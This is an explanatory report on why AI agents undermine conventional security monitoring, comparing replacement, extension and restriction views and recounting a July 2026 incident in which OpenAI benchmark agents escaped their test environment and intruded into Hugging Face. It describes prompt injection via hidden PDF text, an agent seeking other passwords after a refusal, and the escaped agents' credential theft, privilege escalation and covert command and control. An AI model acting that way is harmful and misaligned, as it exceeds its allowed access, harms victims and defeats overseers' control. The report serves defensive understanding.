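# Why AI agents break the predictability assumptions of conventional security

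## What security monitoring expects to stay the same

Security monitoring is the practice of recording activity on an organisation's computers and networks and searching the records for signs of attack. Larger organisations assign this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who use software to sift the records, decide which oddities matter and act on them. Their methods developed over about forty years. For most of that time, the attackers were people using tools they had written or bought, and the monitored accounts belonged to staff or to programs that did the same job every night.

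An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (a web browser, a command line, a company's email) that chooses its own sequence of actions towards a goal. Intruders now use agents to break into networks, and companies use them to write software, answer customers and maintain servers. In both cases, nobody writes the steps in advance, and two runs of the same job can go differently. How much that matters depends on the assumptions built into security monitoring. The easiest way to see them is to follow one event from the machine where it happens to the person who deals with it.

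### From an event to a response

In a hypothetical case, a program on an accountant's laptop opens the file where the web browser keeps saved passwords. Four seconds later, the program connects to an internet domain that nobody in the company has contacted before.

So far there are only two events, a file access on the laptop and a domain lookup. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an event as "any observable occurrence that involves computing assets" in its guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Every login attempt and software update fits that definition, so the laptop alone may produce thousands of events a day. Monitoring works from telemetry, the records of processes, logins, network connections and API calls (requests from one program to another). A sensor on the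 laptop records the file access, and the company's name server, which translates domains into addresses, records the lookup. Both records go to a central store, where a security information and event management system (SIEM) joins records from different sources so that the company can see the file access and the lookup together.

The software then compares the joined records with three sorts of reference material.

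One sort is a list of indicators of compromise. An indicator is a trace of a known attack that a defender can search for elsewhere, such as an address, a domain, or a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If another company has already found the domain in an intrusion and shared it, the laptop's connection produces a match. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) describes the life of an indicator as a cycle. Defenders discover an indicator by investigating an attack, assess how far to trust it, share it, and deploy it in firewalls and other controls. They react to matches, which often lead to further discoveries, and retire the indicator when it goes stale. Even a good match can be ambiguous. The domain might belong to a command and control server, which an attacker uses to direct compromised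 machines, but that server might itself be a hacked machine that its owner still uses for legitimate purposes.

A behaviour rule fires on a kind of action, such as reading stored passwords, rather than on a list of known files or addresses. People who write these rules think in terms of techniques, which are ways of achieving a step of an attack whatever tool the attacker uses. The non-profit MITRE keeps a widely used public catalogue of techniques called ATT&CK. A rule that fires whenever a program other than the browser opens the browser's password file would flag the accountant's laptop even if both the program and the domain were brand new.

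The third comparison is with a baseline, a statistical description of what an account, device or program normally does. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) products compute baselines from past telemetry and flag departures from them. Contacting a new domain is a small departure for an accountant, who regularly deals with new suppliers, but a larger one for a program that read passwords seconds earlier.

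If the rule fires and the SIEM raises an alert, the alert joins a queue. Nelson and colleagues note that the volume of potentially adverse events is generally high, and they advise organisations to use software to reduce it to a subset that people can review. They add that anomalies can have benign causes. For example, the program on the laptop may be a new password manager importing the accountant's logins. An analyst therefore begins with triage, a quick review to establish whether an incident has occurred, how severe it is and how urgently it needs attention. United States law defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

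If the analyst declares an incident, responders start with containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. They might cut the laptop off from the network, which security software can also do automatically. The next step is eradication, in which they delete the malicious program, disable the stolen accounts and close the hole the attacker came in through. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups and change the passwords. Meanwhile, they search other machines for the same traces, because a superficial search can leave the intruder active elsewhere indefinitely. The company may then send the hash and the domain to others in its industry as threat intelligence, which is shared knowledge of attackers, their indicators and their techniques that helps recipients recognise the next attack.

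### Denning's hypothesis

Statistical security monitoring originated in Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper "An Intrusion-Detection Model". Denning, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International, hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so a defender can detect violations by looking for abnormal patterns in the system's audit records, the telemetry of the time.

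In Denning's model, subjects (users, and programs acting for them) perform actions on objects (files, programs, devices), and each action leaves an audit record. The system uses these records to build profiles, which describe statistically how a given subject usually behaves towards a given object, such as how often a user logs in or how much processor time a program consumes. When a new observation differs too much from the profile, the system writes an anomaly record. Denning gave examples of abuse that such a system might catch. Somebody guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins. An intruder using a programmer's account may connect at a different hour or from a different place, and may browse directories rather than edit and compile code as the programmer usually does.

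Anomaly detection does not require the defender to know about the attack in advance. A list of indicators can only contain what somebody has already seen, but a profile of the programmer's normal behavior can also work against a thief with entirely new tools. Under Denning's hypothesis, misuse is abnormal, but an analyst responding to an alert has to infer misuse from abnormality, which is less reliable. Even if every theft is abnormal, nearly all abnormal activity could be innocent if staff often do unusual things and thefts are rare, and the alerts could then be of little use.

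Later researchers extended profiles from people to programs, for instance by recording the short sequences of requests that a Unix program makes to the operating system. The method suited programs well because their code is fixed. If a mail server has made the same few hundred sequences of requests for a month, a new one is a plausible sign that something is wrong. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, complained that researchers had carried Denning's assumptions about single machines over to networks "essentially unaltered", and they questioned whether the assumptions applied there. This dispute predates language models, so AI agents are not the first challenge to Denning's 1987 assumptions.

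### The four regularities

The pipeline depends on four expectations about the world. Each supports a different function, and one can fail while the rest hold, though they are easy to lump together as "predictability".

Threat intelligence and indicators depend on attacks recurring from one victim to the next. Nelson and colleagues justify sharing them on the grounds that the same threats and attacks hit several organisations at once. They also explain that attackers pay to develop or buy exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and to deploy them, so they want to reuse them, and defenders who share ways of detecting an exploit reduce the return on that investment. A useful set of indicators can be small. Paine and colleagues describe one for APT33, a group that the security industry judges to be state-sponsored, made up of nine file hashes and email subject lines, five addresses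 and seven domain names. Any organisation that received those 21 items could search its own network for the group, but the search was worthwhile only because APT33 might use some of them again. An indicator that can never be linked to a later attack does little more than help describe the original one. Some indicators are more likely to recur than others, because attackers can easily change a file's hash but find it much harder to change how they work.

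Behavioral baselines require an account, device or program to keep behaving in its usual way long enough for defenders to collect a history and then use it. Unlike lists of indicators, they don't depend on an attacker reusing tools against more than one victim. An intruder who builds new tools for every target will evade a list of indicators but may still stand out against three months of an accountant's normal activity. Conversely, a company whose staff behave too erratically for a useful baseline may still find it easy to detect an intruder's well-known tools by matching their hashes.

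Alerts depend on harmful and useful acts looking different in the telemetry, which records actions but rarely their purposes. If a thief and a password manager open the same password file through the same system call, the two records are identical, and later analysis can't separate them unless some neighbouring record differs. Behaviour rules are especially exposed to this problem. A rule that flags reads of that file works well in a company where almost nothing legitimate reads it, but gets steadily worse as the number of legitimate readers grows, even if the rule itself doesn't change. The usual measure of the damage is alert precision, the share of alerts that point to something harmful. Precision falls when useful acts come to resemble harmful ones, and also when harmful acts are rare.

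Finally, incident response assumes that attacks unfold slowly enough for people to keep up. Nelson and colleagues recall that when NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and responders usually finished within a day or two; now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. The current guidance encourages automatic containment but also recommends that incident handlers be able to choose containment actions by hand. It treats several decisions as matters for deliberation, such as whether to restore service at once or investigate first, and whether to steer the intruder into an isolated environment and watch. It tells the team to consult the legal department before trying the latter, and warns that the delay is dangerous because the attacker may gain further access in the meantime. This approach makes sense if the team has time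 to meet between the alert and the serious damage, but much less sense if that interval is ninety seconds.

Pace also affects recurrence, since an indicator has to reach the next victim before the attacker does.

### How an agent works, and why its runs differ

A language model by itself only produces text. It computes a probability for every fragment that could come next in a given text, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program that adds to the model's input a description of some tools and how to request them. When the output contains a request, the program carries it out (runs the command, fetches the page, queries the database) and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a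 limit on time or money.

In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle as planning, acting, reflecting and improving, and add a short-term memory for the current task and often a long-term memory that carries over between tasks. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, considers an agent's most important capability to be checking its results and trying a different approach after an error. Suppose a manager asks an agent for last month's sales figures. The agent queries the sales database but is refused because its account lacks permission. That refusal becomes part of the input to the next turn of the loop, where the agent may search the shared drive for an exported copy, message the manager, or look through configuration files for another password, even though no programmer wrote any of those branches.

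Several separate causes make such runs hard to predict, and they call for different remedies.

Random sampling is the one people usually mean when they describe language models as non-deterministic. The model gives each possible fragment *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software draws the next fragment with probability

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. Small differences compound over a long task: if two runs had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing at each of 20 independent choices, they would agree all the way through only about 36 per cent of the time. That sounds worse for a defender than it probably is. Cisco Talos note that the execution may vary each time even when the agent consistently completes the task, and many of the variations (a differently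 worded query, two files read in the other order) make little difference to the telemetry. An operator can also turn the temperature down.

A conventional program responds to input along branches that somebody wrote and could in principle list. For an agent, any text that enters the loop can change the next action, whether it comes from an email, a web page or an error message. The range of things the agent might do therefore depends on everyone who can put text in front of it.

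Adaptation after failure does not depend on chance. Even at the lowest temperature, with every input held fixed, an agent refused by the sales database would still try something else. A blocked script stops or repeats the same request, and its log shows the failure, whereas an agent may find another way in. The telemetry after a block is therefore partly a product of the block, and a defender who adds a new restriction may see behaviour the next day that no earlier record contains.

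An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly between runs when its model, prompt or tools change. For example, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, an employee rewrites the agent's standing instructions, or someone connects it to the payments system. The account name and server stay the same. When behaviour varies because of random sampling, enough runs reveal the spread. More history from before a change does not help in the same way, because it describes what is in effect a different agent.

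How predictable an agent is depends on its design. Lazer and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy. At level 0, a system returns one response to one request; at level 2, it uses tools with preset logic; at level 4, it plans, acts and learns continuously. They argue that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit at higher levels. The scale classifies designs and does not measure how much a particular agent's behaviour varies between runs, but it does show that the word "agent" covers some fairly predictable software.

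Agents are awkward to monitor because they fall between the two older kinds of identity. SOCs expected people's behaviour to vary and software's to be regular. An agent is software and often runs under the sort of account a nightly backup job would use, but its behaviour can vary like a person's.

### Attacking, authorised and hijacked agents

Many arguments about agents and security go wrong because people have different agents in mind. Cisco Talos distinguishes agents that organisations deploy for their own purposes from malicious ones, and a third category between the two is also useful.

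An attacking agent is any agent that carries out an intrusion, even if its owner never asked for one. Some of the agents Cisco Talos expects would only watch a human intruder's console and suggest commands. At the other extreme, an agent would run entirely inside the victim's network, with its own copy of a model, and contact its operator only when it had finished. This would leave defenders very little command and control traffic to find.

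An authorised agent is one that an organisation or its staff run with legitimate access. It can do damage without an attacker, since it may destroy or expose data while successfully completing its task. Such damage does not fit easily within the legal definition of an incident. If an agent wipes a database it had authority to use, whether that counts as an incident may depend on whether an acceptable-use policy covers agents.

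A hijacked agent is an authorised agent that follows someone else's instructions while keeping its legitimate access. Attackers usually hijack agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them. For example, a supplier might send an invoice-processing agent a PDF that contains, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives its employer's instructions and the text of the PDF as one continuous input, and nothing in the way it computes the next fragment of text guarantees that it will treat the employer's instructions as commands and the PDF as data. If the attack works, the telemetry shows the usual account on the usual server sending an email, which is routine activity for that account.

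An argument that is sound for one of these agents may not apply to another. The claim that agents will write new tools for every victim, and so make shared indicators worthless, is about attacking agents. The company's own agent runs from an installation that the company can list and fingerprint. The claim that agents behave too variably for anyone to learn a baseline is about authorised agents. If an attacking agent gets into the accountant's account, the relevant baseline is the accountant's, and an erratic intruder should be easier to notice against it. Least privilege, the practice of giving an identity only the access its task needs, also affects each agent differently. It limits what an authorised agent can do by mistake and what a hijacked one can do on a stranger's behalf. An attacking agent from outside starts with no permissions and has only those it steals, so tight permissions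 restrain it only through the accounts it captures.

Human behavior never fully followed any of the four regularities. Paine and colleagues record that attackers often changed their file hashes between campaigns and, somewhat less often, their addresses and domains. Some malware had long used an algorithm to generate new domain names so that no fixed list could keep up. Staff change jobs, travel, and work until midnight at the end of the financial year. Administrators run commands that look exactly like an intruder's. Cisco Talos grants that agents are non-deterministic and work by trial and error, but calls the problem "not a new challenge". That is right about the kind of problem, because monitoring has always relied on behavior that is only partly regular.

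Agents may change how much recurrence, stability, visible difference and time security monitoring can rely on. A list of indicators can miss most attacks and still be worth the small effort of maintaining it, as long as some attackers are too lazy to change their methods. A baseline can vary a good deal before an attacker's activity blends into it. How much of each property remains once agents are at work has to be measured, and the answer may differ among the four.

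## Three views of what AI agents change

Security specialists disagree about how much of that regularity remains with agents. Some argue that the old assumptions fail and monitoring needs a new model (the replacement view). Others expect existing detection to extend to agents, because an intruder still has to do much the same things to succeed (the extension view). A third group would rather restrict what agents can do than depend on predicting them (the restriction view). Hardly anyone holds just one of these views, and many of their advocates work for companies that sell the remedies they recommend.

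### Replacement: the assumptions fail

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argued for replacement in an April 2026 paper. Much of the paper's evidence comes from vendors' posts and surveys, so its reasoning is more useful than its evidence. The reasoning starts from four properties of the agents that organisations run.

Agents often have short-lived identities. A company may give an agent an access token for one task and revoke it ten minutes later, and some agents start sub-agents with their own credentials. A UEBA product that needs thirty days of history to compute a baseline can't compute one for an identity that lasts ten minutes, so it has no record of normal behavior to compare that identity's actions against.

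Agents also vary their sequences of actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may act differently even when their prompts look identical. An agent that takes ten steps and chooses among six tools at each has about 60 million possible sequences. A month of a hundred runs a day would cover at most 0.005 per cent of them. Real agents use some sequences far more often than others, so this calculation overstates the difficulty, but a monitor that flags every unfamiliar sequence would still flag much ordinary work.

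The third property is broad legitimate access. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and exploits it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, because a trusted identity carried out every action and the audit logs look legitimate.

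Finally, the harm may be visible only across a sequence of actions. *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* (Willbanks, 2026) gives the example of a developer who uses an AI assistant to summarise source code. Later the assistant opens repositories it has never opened before, calls new APIs and starts communicating externally. An analyst who saw only one of those actions would probably have no reason to stop it.

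Security teams can already work around each of these properties when it occurs alone. A new contractor's account has no history either, so analysts compare it with other contractors' accounts. Administrators behave erratically, so analysts loosen the thresholds for them. When related events happen days apart, investigators connect them. In agents the properties occur together, and one can undermine the workaround for another. Comparing an agent with its peers helps little if the peers all behave differently, and joining events into a sequence is difficult if the identity that links them expires halfway through. This combination is the strongest argument for a new model, because it explains why a SOC that copes well with erratic administrators might still fail with agents.

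Willbanks, a product marketing manager at the security analytics company Exabeam, writes that most detection models assume predictable behaviour, clear violations and short time windows, and that "AI agents break all three". She grants that rules catch violations and that traditional UEBA catches unusual human behaviour, but says neither keeps enough context about a software identity over time. Exabeam sells a remedy called Agent Behavior Analytics, which models an agent's normal workflows and chains of API calls and flags departures from them.

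That remedy relies on baselines, so Exabeam's product can work only if agents behave stably at some level. Willbanks's claim must therefore be narrower than her slogan suggests. An agent's individual steps may vary, but its role and the systems it accesses in that role must stay steady enough for the software to learn. She predicts that software analysing long sequences of actions will find misuse that rules and older analytics miss, but she offers no measurements.

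The properties the Alliance describes fit authorised agents, including hijacked ones, but apply much less to an intruder's own agent. People who want a new model for agents used in attacks therefore need a separate argument. They usually argue that an agent can rewrite its tools and change its plan when a defence stops it, so it may leave nothing for last year's rules to match. If so, lists of indicators would quickly lose value, and defenders would have to learn the habits of a kind of attacker they have rarely observed.

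### Extension: intruders still have the same work to do

In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco rejects the common saying that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one way in. After getting in, an intruder still has to explore the network, secure a way back, move between machines and reach the target. A defender who notices any one of those steps has a chance to stop the attack.

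David Bianco, who writes for the SIEM vendor Splunk, argues that AI has generally not produced new styles of attack, and that the standard models of an intrusion remain valid for agents. These models include ATT&CK; the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into ordered stages; and Bianco's own Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the traces of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change, from file hashes (the easiest) to the attacker's methods (the hardest). An agent that goes through the familiar stages using familiar techniques can trigger existing behaviour rules, whether or not a person is at the keyboard.

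Each stage of an intrusion gives the defender another chance to catch the attacker. In a simplified case, suppose there are eight stages and the defender has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching the attacker at each. The attacker gets through all eight unnoticed with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so the defender catches most attempts. However, agents make it easy to try repeatedly. If the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰, or about 84 per cent.

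Bianco concedes that attempts take little effort. He writes that an attacker can succeed with an AI that fails 95 per cent of the time, whereas a defender whose AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time is either overwhelmed by false positives or lets real attacks through. But he argues that exposure is irreversible. A defender who identifies a tool, a technique or a server can fingerprint it, block it and warn everyone else, so the attacker can't use it again. The ten attempts in the calculation are therefore not independent, because each failure makes the next attempt easier to catch. Bianco's case depends heavily on whether what a defender learns from one attack still applies to the next.

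Bianco also expects attacking agents to behave more predictably than people, because their training and optimisation targets shape what they do. He thinks they will fall for honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract intruders, where a human would be suspicious. He gives no data for either prediction. Elastic Security Labs, the research group of another SIEM vendor, provides some early support for the first. It examined five frameworks for running offensive agents, found that they acted in bursts of two to 25 seconds, and published a query for finding their traces.

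Bianco concedes that agents gain a good deal from speed and volume. An agent may finish in minutes what used to take days or weeks, work across hundreds of machines at once, and explore a network more thoroughly than a person could justify. It may also produce more log entries than a careful human intruder would, but they arrive faster than analysts can read them. He also expects more incidents, and warns that overloaded teams will investigate superficially and miss compromises. He concludes that defenders will keep their advantage only if they automate.

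OpenAI took a similar view in its August 2026 technical report on an intrusion by its own agents, which had escaped from an internal test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote that groups of cooperating agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication matter as much as ever. It also called such groups a dramatic shift in what attackers can do, and advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction, proceeds step by step or is limited by a person's attention. The two statements are compatible if the "rules" are what an intruder has to accomplish, and the shift is in how fast, how cheaply and in how many places at once they can do it.

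Attackers' methods might outlast their tools because, as Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* puts it, "Attacker objectives constrain behavior." However often an agent rewrote its password stealer, each version would still have to open the browser's password file. Vectra, which sells detection products, adds that detecting one such action in isolation is not enough.

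In a second post from Vectra AI, the author admits that the intrusion at Hugging Face strained their own long-standing advice. They had told defenders to track criminal groups by behaviour, since groups change their names but keep the same people and methods. But Hugging Face could not tell which model had powered the agents, and there was no threat actor to name. Detection rules based on behaviour would still work in such a case. Threat intelligence would be harder, because analysts usually file behaviour under the group responsible and use that record to guess what the group will do next.

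Elastic advises people who write detection rules against exempting whole tools. It prefers to detect outcomes, such as a process that reads stored credentials, contacts an unusual destination or arranges to keep running after a restart. Coding agents open command shells and download software all day, so rules that watch for those actions fire constantly when a company's developers run these agents. The easy fix is to exempt anything a coding agent launches, but that would also exempt a hijacked agent.

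Coding agents can also cause such outcomes without an attacker. Elastic Security Labs describes agents that open reverse tunnels, which are connections from inside a network that let outsiders reach a program there. A developer may only have wanted to show a colleague an unfinished application. Elastic would still treat the tunnel as high severity because it exposes the application to the internet, so analysts do not have to infer intent before acting. This approach does not reduce the number of alerts. Elastic concedes that attacks by agents cause a surge in alerts, and proposes using language models to help sort them.

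Kumar Sharad, who also writes for Splunk, makes the corresponding claim about authorised agents in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, calling an agent a "new entity type, not a new paradigm". Sharad would apply the usual procedure of behavioural analytics. An analyst converts raw timestamps and usernames into features, such as how often an action happens, how rare it is and how far it has drifted from the past, then picks a detection technique and tests it. Sharad sees telemetry as the first obstacle, because defenders need records of an agent's tool calls before they can model them.

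Sharad grants that agents are not merely faster scripts, and that their work may fit neither the baselines for people nor those for automation. A defender who judges an agent by human standards may get many false positives because of its speed, while one who treats it as ordinary automation may miss a real anomaly. His post advertises training sessions at a Splunk conference, one of which ends with a Splunk product catching a simulated attack. Splunk therefore has as much to gain from the view that agents continue existing security problems as Exabeam has from the view that they create new ones.

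### Restriction: limit what an agent can do

An organisation does not need to predict what an agent will do next if nothing the agent can do would cause much damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors take this view. They advise that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

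One of their scenarios shows the benefit of limiting an agent's permissions. A company gives an agent write access to the whole file system to install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs while it is there. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. A detection system would have to recognise that one deletion, among all the files the agent changes during maintenance, destroys evidence. If the agent had no write access to logs, the deletion would fail, and the company would not need to work out what the insider intended or how the agent would interpret the prompt.

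The agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, so they want these limits to hold whether or not the agent cooperates. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The agent cannot change its own privileges, and a request to delete records waits until a person has reviewed it. To decide where to put such checks, the agencies suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them. If this reasoning is right, agents will still surprise companies that confine them well, but mostly in small and reversible ways.

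The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, returned to the subject on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice calls for sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access. UK Defence Journal quotes the NCSC's Whitehouse as saying that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

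Some practitioners go further. IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* reports the advice of Brian Golumbeck, who runs the AI practice at the security firm Optiv. He argues that each agent should have a defined scope, and that if it tries to do something outside that scope "you should kill it". An automatic block stops useful work if the scope is too narrow. The organisation could instead refer the action to a person for a decision, but that person must be available, informed and not fatigued by repeated approval requests.

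The agencies that advocate restriction accept that it reduces efficiency. They also admit that fixed permission checks often fail to capture the context in which an agent makes a decision, and that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Restriction also still requires some prediction, because someone has to decide beforehand what access the task requires. This is difficult when an agent's main attraction is that it finds its own way to do the task. Cunningham (2026) makes this point in *AI Agents*, a commentary written for the security vendor Darktrace on the NCSC's advice. She writes that sandboxes, credentials and approval rules all reflect a judgement about how the system will behave, and that real use may prove the judgement wrong. She therefore wants monitoring to supply the evidence for adjusting the limits. Darktrace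 sells such monitoring, but her point holds regardless.

### Where the views overlap

Whitehouse objects only to relying on detection alone, and the official guidance is compatible with much of the other views. The agencies recommend monitoring running agents for anomalies with rules or behavioural baselines, as both Willbanks and Sharad do. They tell organisations to manage AI security within established frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, which is close to what Bianco and OpenAI advise. They also share one of the replacement camp's concerns, warning that if an attacker impersonates a trusted agent, models that detect departures from normal behaviour may miss the attacker until an anomaly appears.

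Willbanks and Sharad propose similar monitoring but describe it differently. Both would record an agent's tool calls, learn its usual workflow and flag access to unfamiliar systems. Willbanks presents this as a new category of analytics, while Sharad presents it as the old discipline applied to a new subject. A company that followed either would collect roughly the same telemetry and would have to test whether its baseline of the agent's normal behavior works.

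Restrictions can make baselines harder or easier to learn. The agencies recommend temporary credentials that expire when a job ends, which give a thief less time to use them but also create the short-lived identities that concern the Alliance. But they also recommend giving each agent a distinct identity, secured with its own cryptographic keys, and listing it in a registry. A company that followed both recommendations could link a month of ten-minute credentials to one agent and study its whole history. The difficulty with short-lived identities is therefore partly a record-keeping problem that a company can fix, though better records would not make the agent's actions any less varied.

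Other disagreements disappear when people specify the agent's role. Bianco, writing about attacking agents, calls them more predictable than people, meaning that they may share habits that a defender could recognise at one victim after another. Willbanks calls agents highly variable, but is writing about authorised agents and means that one agent may do the same job differently each time. Both could be right, even if the two agents run on the same model.

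Golumbeck's rule likewise applies only to an organisation's own agents, because the victim of an intrusion cannot set the scope of the intruder's agent. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' role depended on whose network was in question. For OpenAI, they were authorised software that had left its permitted environment, so tighter confinement was an obvious remedy. Hugging Face faced them as outside attackers and could not control what they might attempt.

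An analyst may not know from telemetry which role an AI agent is playing. Jon Baker of AttackIQ, a company that tests security controls, told IT Brew that an outsider working through an AI agent might behave much like an organisation's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He suggests examining what happened before and after the attempted access, and concentrating on choke-points, such as gaining higher privileges, that an intruder must pass before doing anything else.

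The three views leave the most room for disagreement about hijacked agents. Suppose a supplier's PDF has hijacked the invoice-processing agent, which is about to send ten old invoices to an outside address. A defender who follows Elastic would look for the unusual destination, but an agent that handles invoices may write to new suppliers every week. A defender who follows Willbanks would look for a departure from the usual workflow, such as opening ten old invoices while processing a new one. That works only if the agent doesn't regularly open old invoices to check a price. A company that follows the official guidance would let the agent email documents only to addresses a person had approved, so employees would have to approve every new supplier. Each approach could prevent the theft, and the better choice depends on what the agent ordinarily does, which none of these arguments describes.

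### The five disputed questions

With the overlaps and the confusions of role set aside, the views part on five questions of fact.

1. *Do traces of one attack still help to catch the next?* Bianco expects a method to stay burned once a defender has exposed it. Kellie Regan of Darktrace, writing in December 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source framework for running attacking agents, agrees that AI has not changed what an intrusion has to do. But she reports that such agents use real credentials and everyday tools, so that there is often nothing on a list of known threats to match. Files and addresses might stop recurring while habits persist, and attackers who have nothing in common except a framework might share the same habits. The restriction camp has the least at stake, since limits on an account apply to intruders that nobody has seen before.

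2. *Can a defender learn what an agent normally does?* Sharad and Willbanks both expect so, given the right telemetry, while the Alliance's properties count against it. The answer may depend on what the baseline describes. An agent that never repeats a sequence of steps might still contact the same four systems every day. A useful baseline would also have to survive a change of model or prompt, or else the defender would need a quick way to build a new one.

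3. *What share of alerts will point to real harm?* Willbanks expects longer context to separate misuse from routine work, and Elastic expects dangerous outcomes to remain informative if companies keep their exemptions narrow. Both depend on how often useful agents read credentials, contact new destinations or open tunnels in the course of their work. A rule that blocks anything outside an agent's scope faces the same difficulty, with the added cost that each false alarm interrupts somebody's task.

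4. *Are limits enough?* They could fail because an agent finds a way around them, or because the actions they permit are sufficient to do harm, as when an agent may read customer records and also send email. They could also hold perfectly and still disappoint, if a useful agent needs so much access that the limits exclude very little. The agencies hedge against all of this by retaining monitoring and incident response. Golumbeck's rule leaves less to monitoring, but it needs a scope that someone can write down in advance.

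5. *Can response keep pace?* Bianco gives defenders minutes, and Regan cites reports of ARTEX intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Both conclude that software has to take some of the first steps, with people supervising. For authorised agents, the agencies have another option, which is to make the agent wait for approval before it does anything with a high impact. No defender can make an intruder's agent wait in the same way, so the answer for attacking agents depends much more on how fast detection and containment can become.

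## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. Some of the agents left the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the benchmark's solutions. Most of the activity came from agents running on an unreleased research model, and some came from agents on GPT-5.6 Sol.

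Advocates of both the replacement view and the extension view can cite this case. The agents wrote their own tools, kept changing addresses and got in through flaws nobody had catalogued. They also stole passwords and took over administrator accounts, as human intruders have done for decades. Both companies published detailed reports on the intrusion.

### The course of the intrusion

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On 27 July, its engineers published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which explains how the agents got in, how they moved between systems and how the investigation worked.

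Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made the processing software return files from the server itself, including access credentials. Elastic notes that earlier attempts had failed because the software fetched data only from approved web addresses. The agent then turned to files already on the server, which that restriction did not cover. A second flaw let agents run their own commands. Hugging Face has since closed both flaws.

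OpenAI dates the first such command to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories. The widest jump in access needed no new flaw. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, traces it to a shared account that had full administrator rights because of a configuration error.

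The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. According to the same passage, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Daily figures from noze show that the activity was spread unevenly over this period.

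| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up command and control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading into clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing further access, cleaning up |

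On the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. An ordinary network scanner can send thousands of requests a minute, but it does not adapt to what it finds. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, draws the same contrast with traditional malware. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account, told the magazine that whenever the agent made a destructive request to a cloud service, it asked for the action to be simulated rather than carried out.

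OpenAI's records show that many agents in separate evaluation runs passed credentials and techniques to one another through an internal server, although Hugging Face writes of "the agent." One agent could find a password and another could use it hours later, so a defender who assumed a single intruder with a single plan would have had trouble making sense of the sequence.

The agents worked from a large number of short-lived sandboxes, and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they rebuilt their tools in each one. They used ordinary public services for command and control rather than setting up their own server. These services included text-sharing sites, a service that records web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. noze counts more than a hundred addresses on the request-recording service that the agents used only once each, so blocking one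 afterwards would have achieved nothing. A list of malicious domains would not have included the services either, because they had good reputations.

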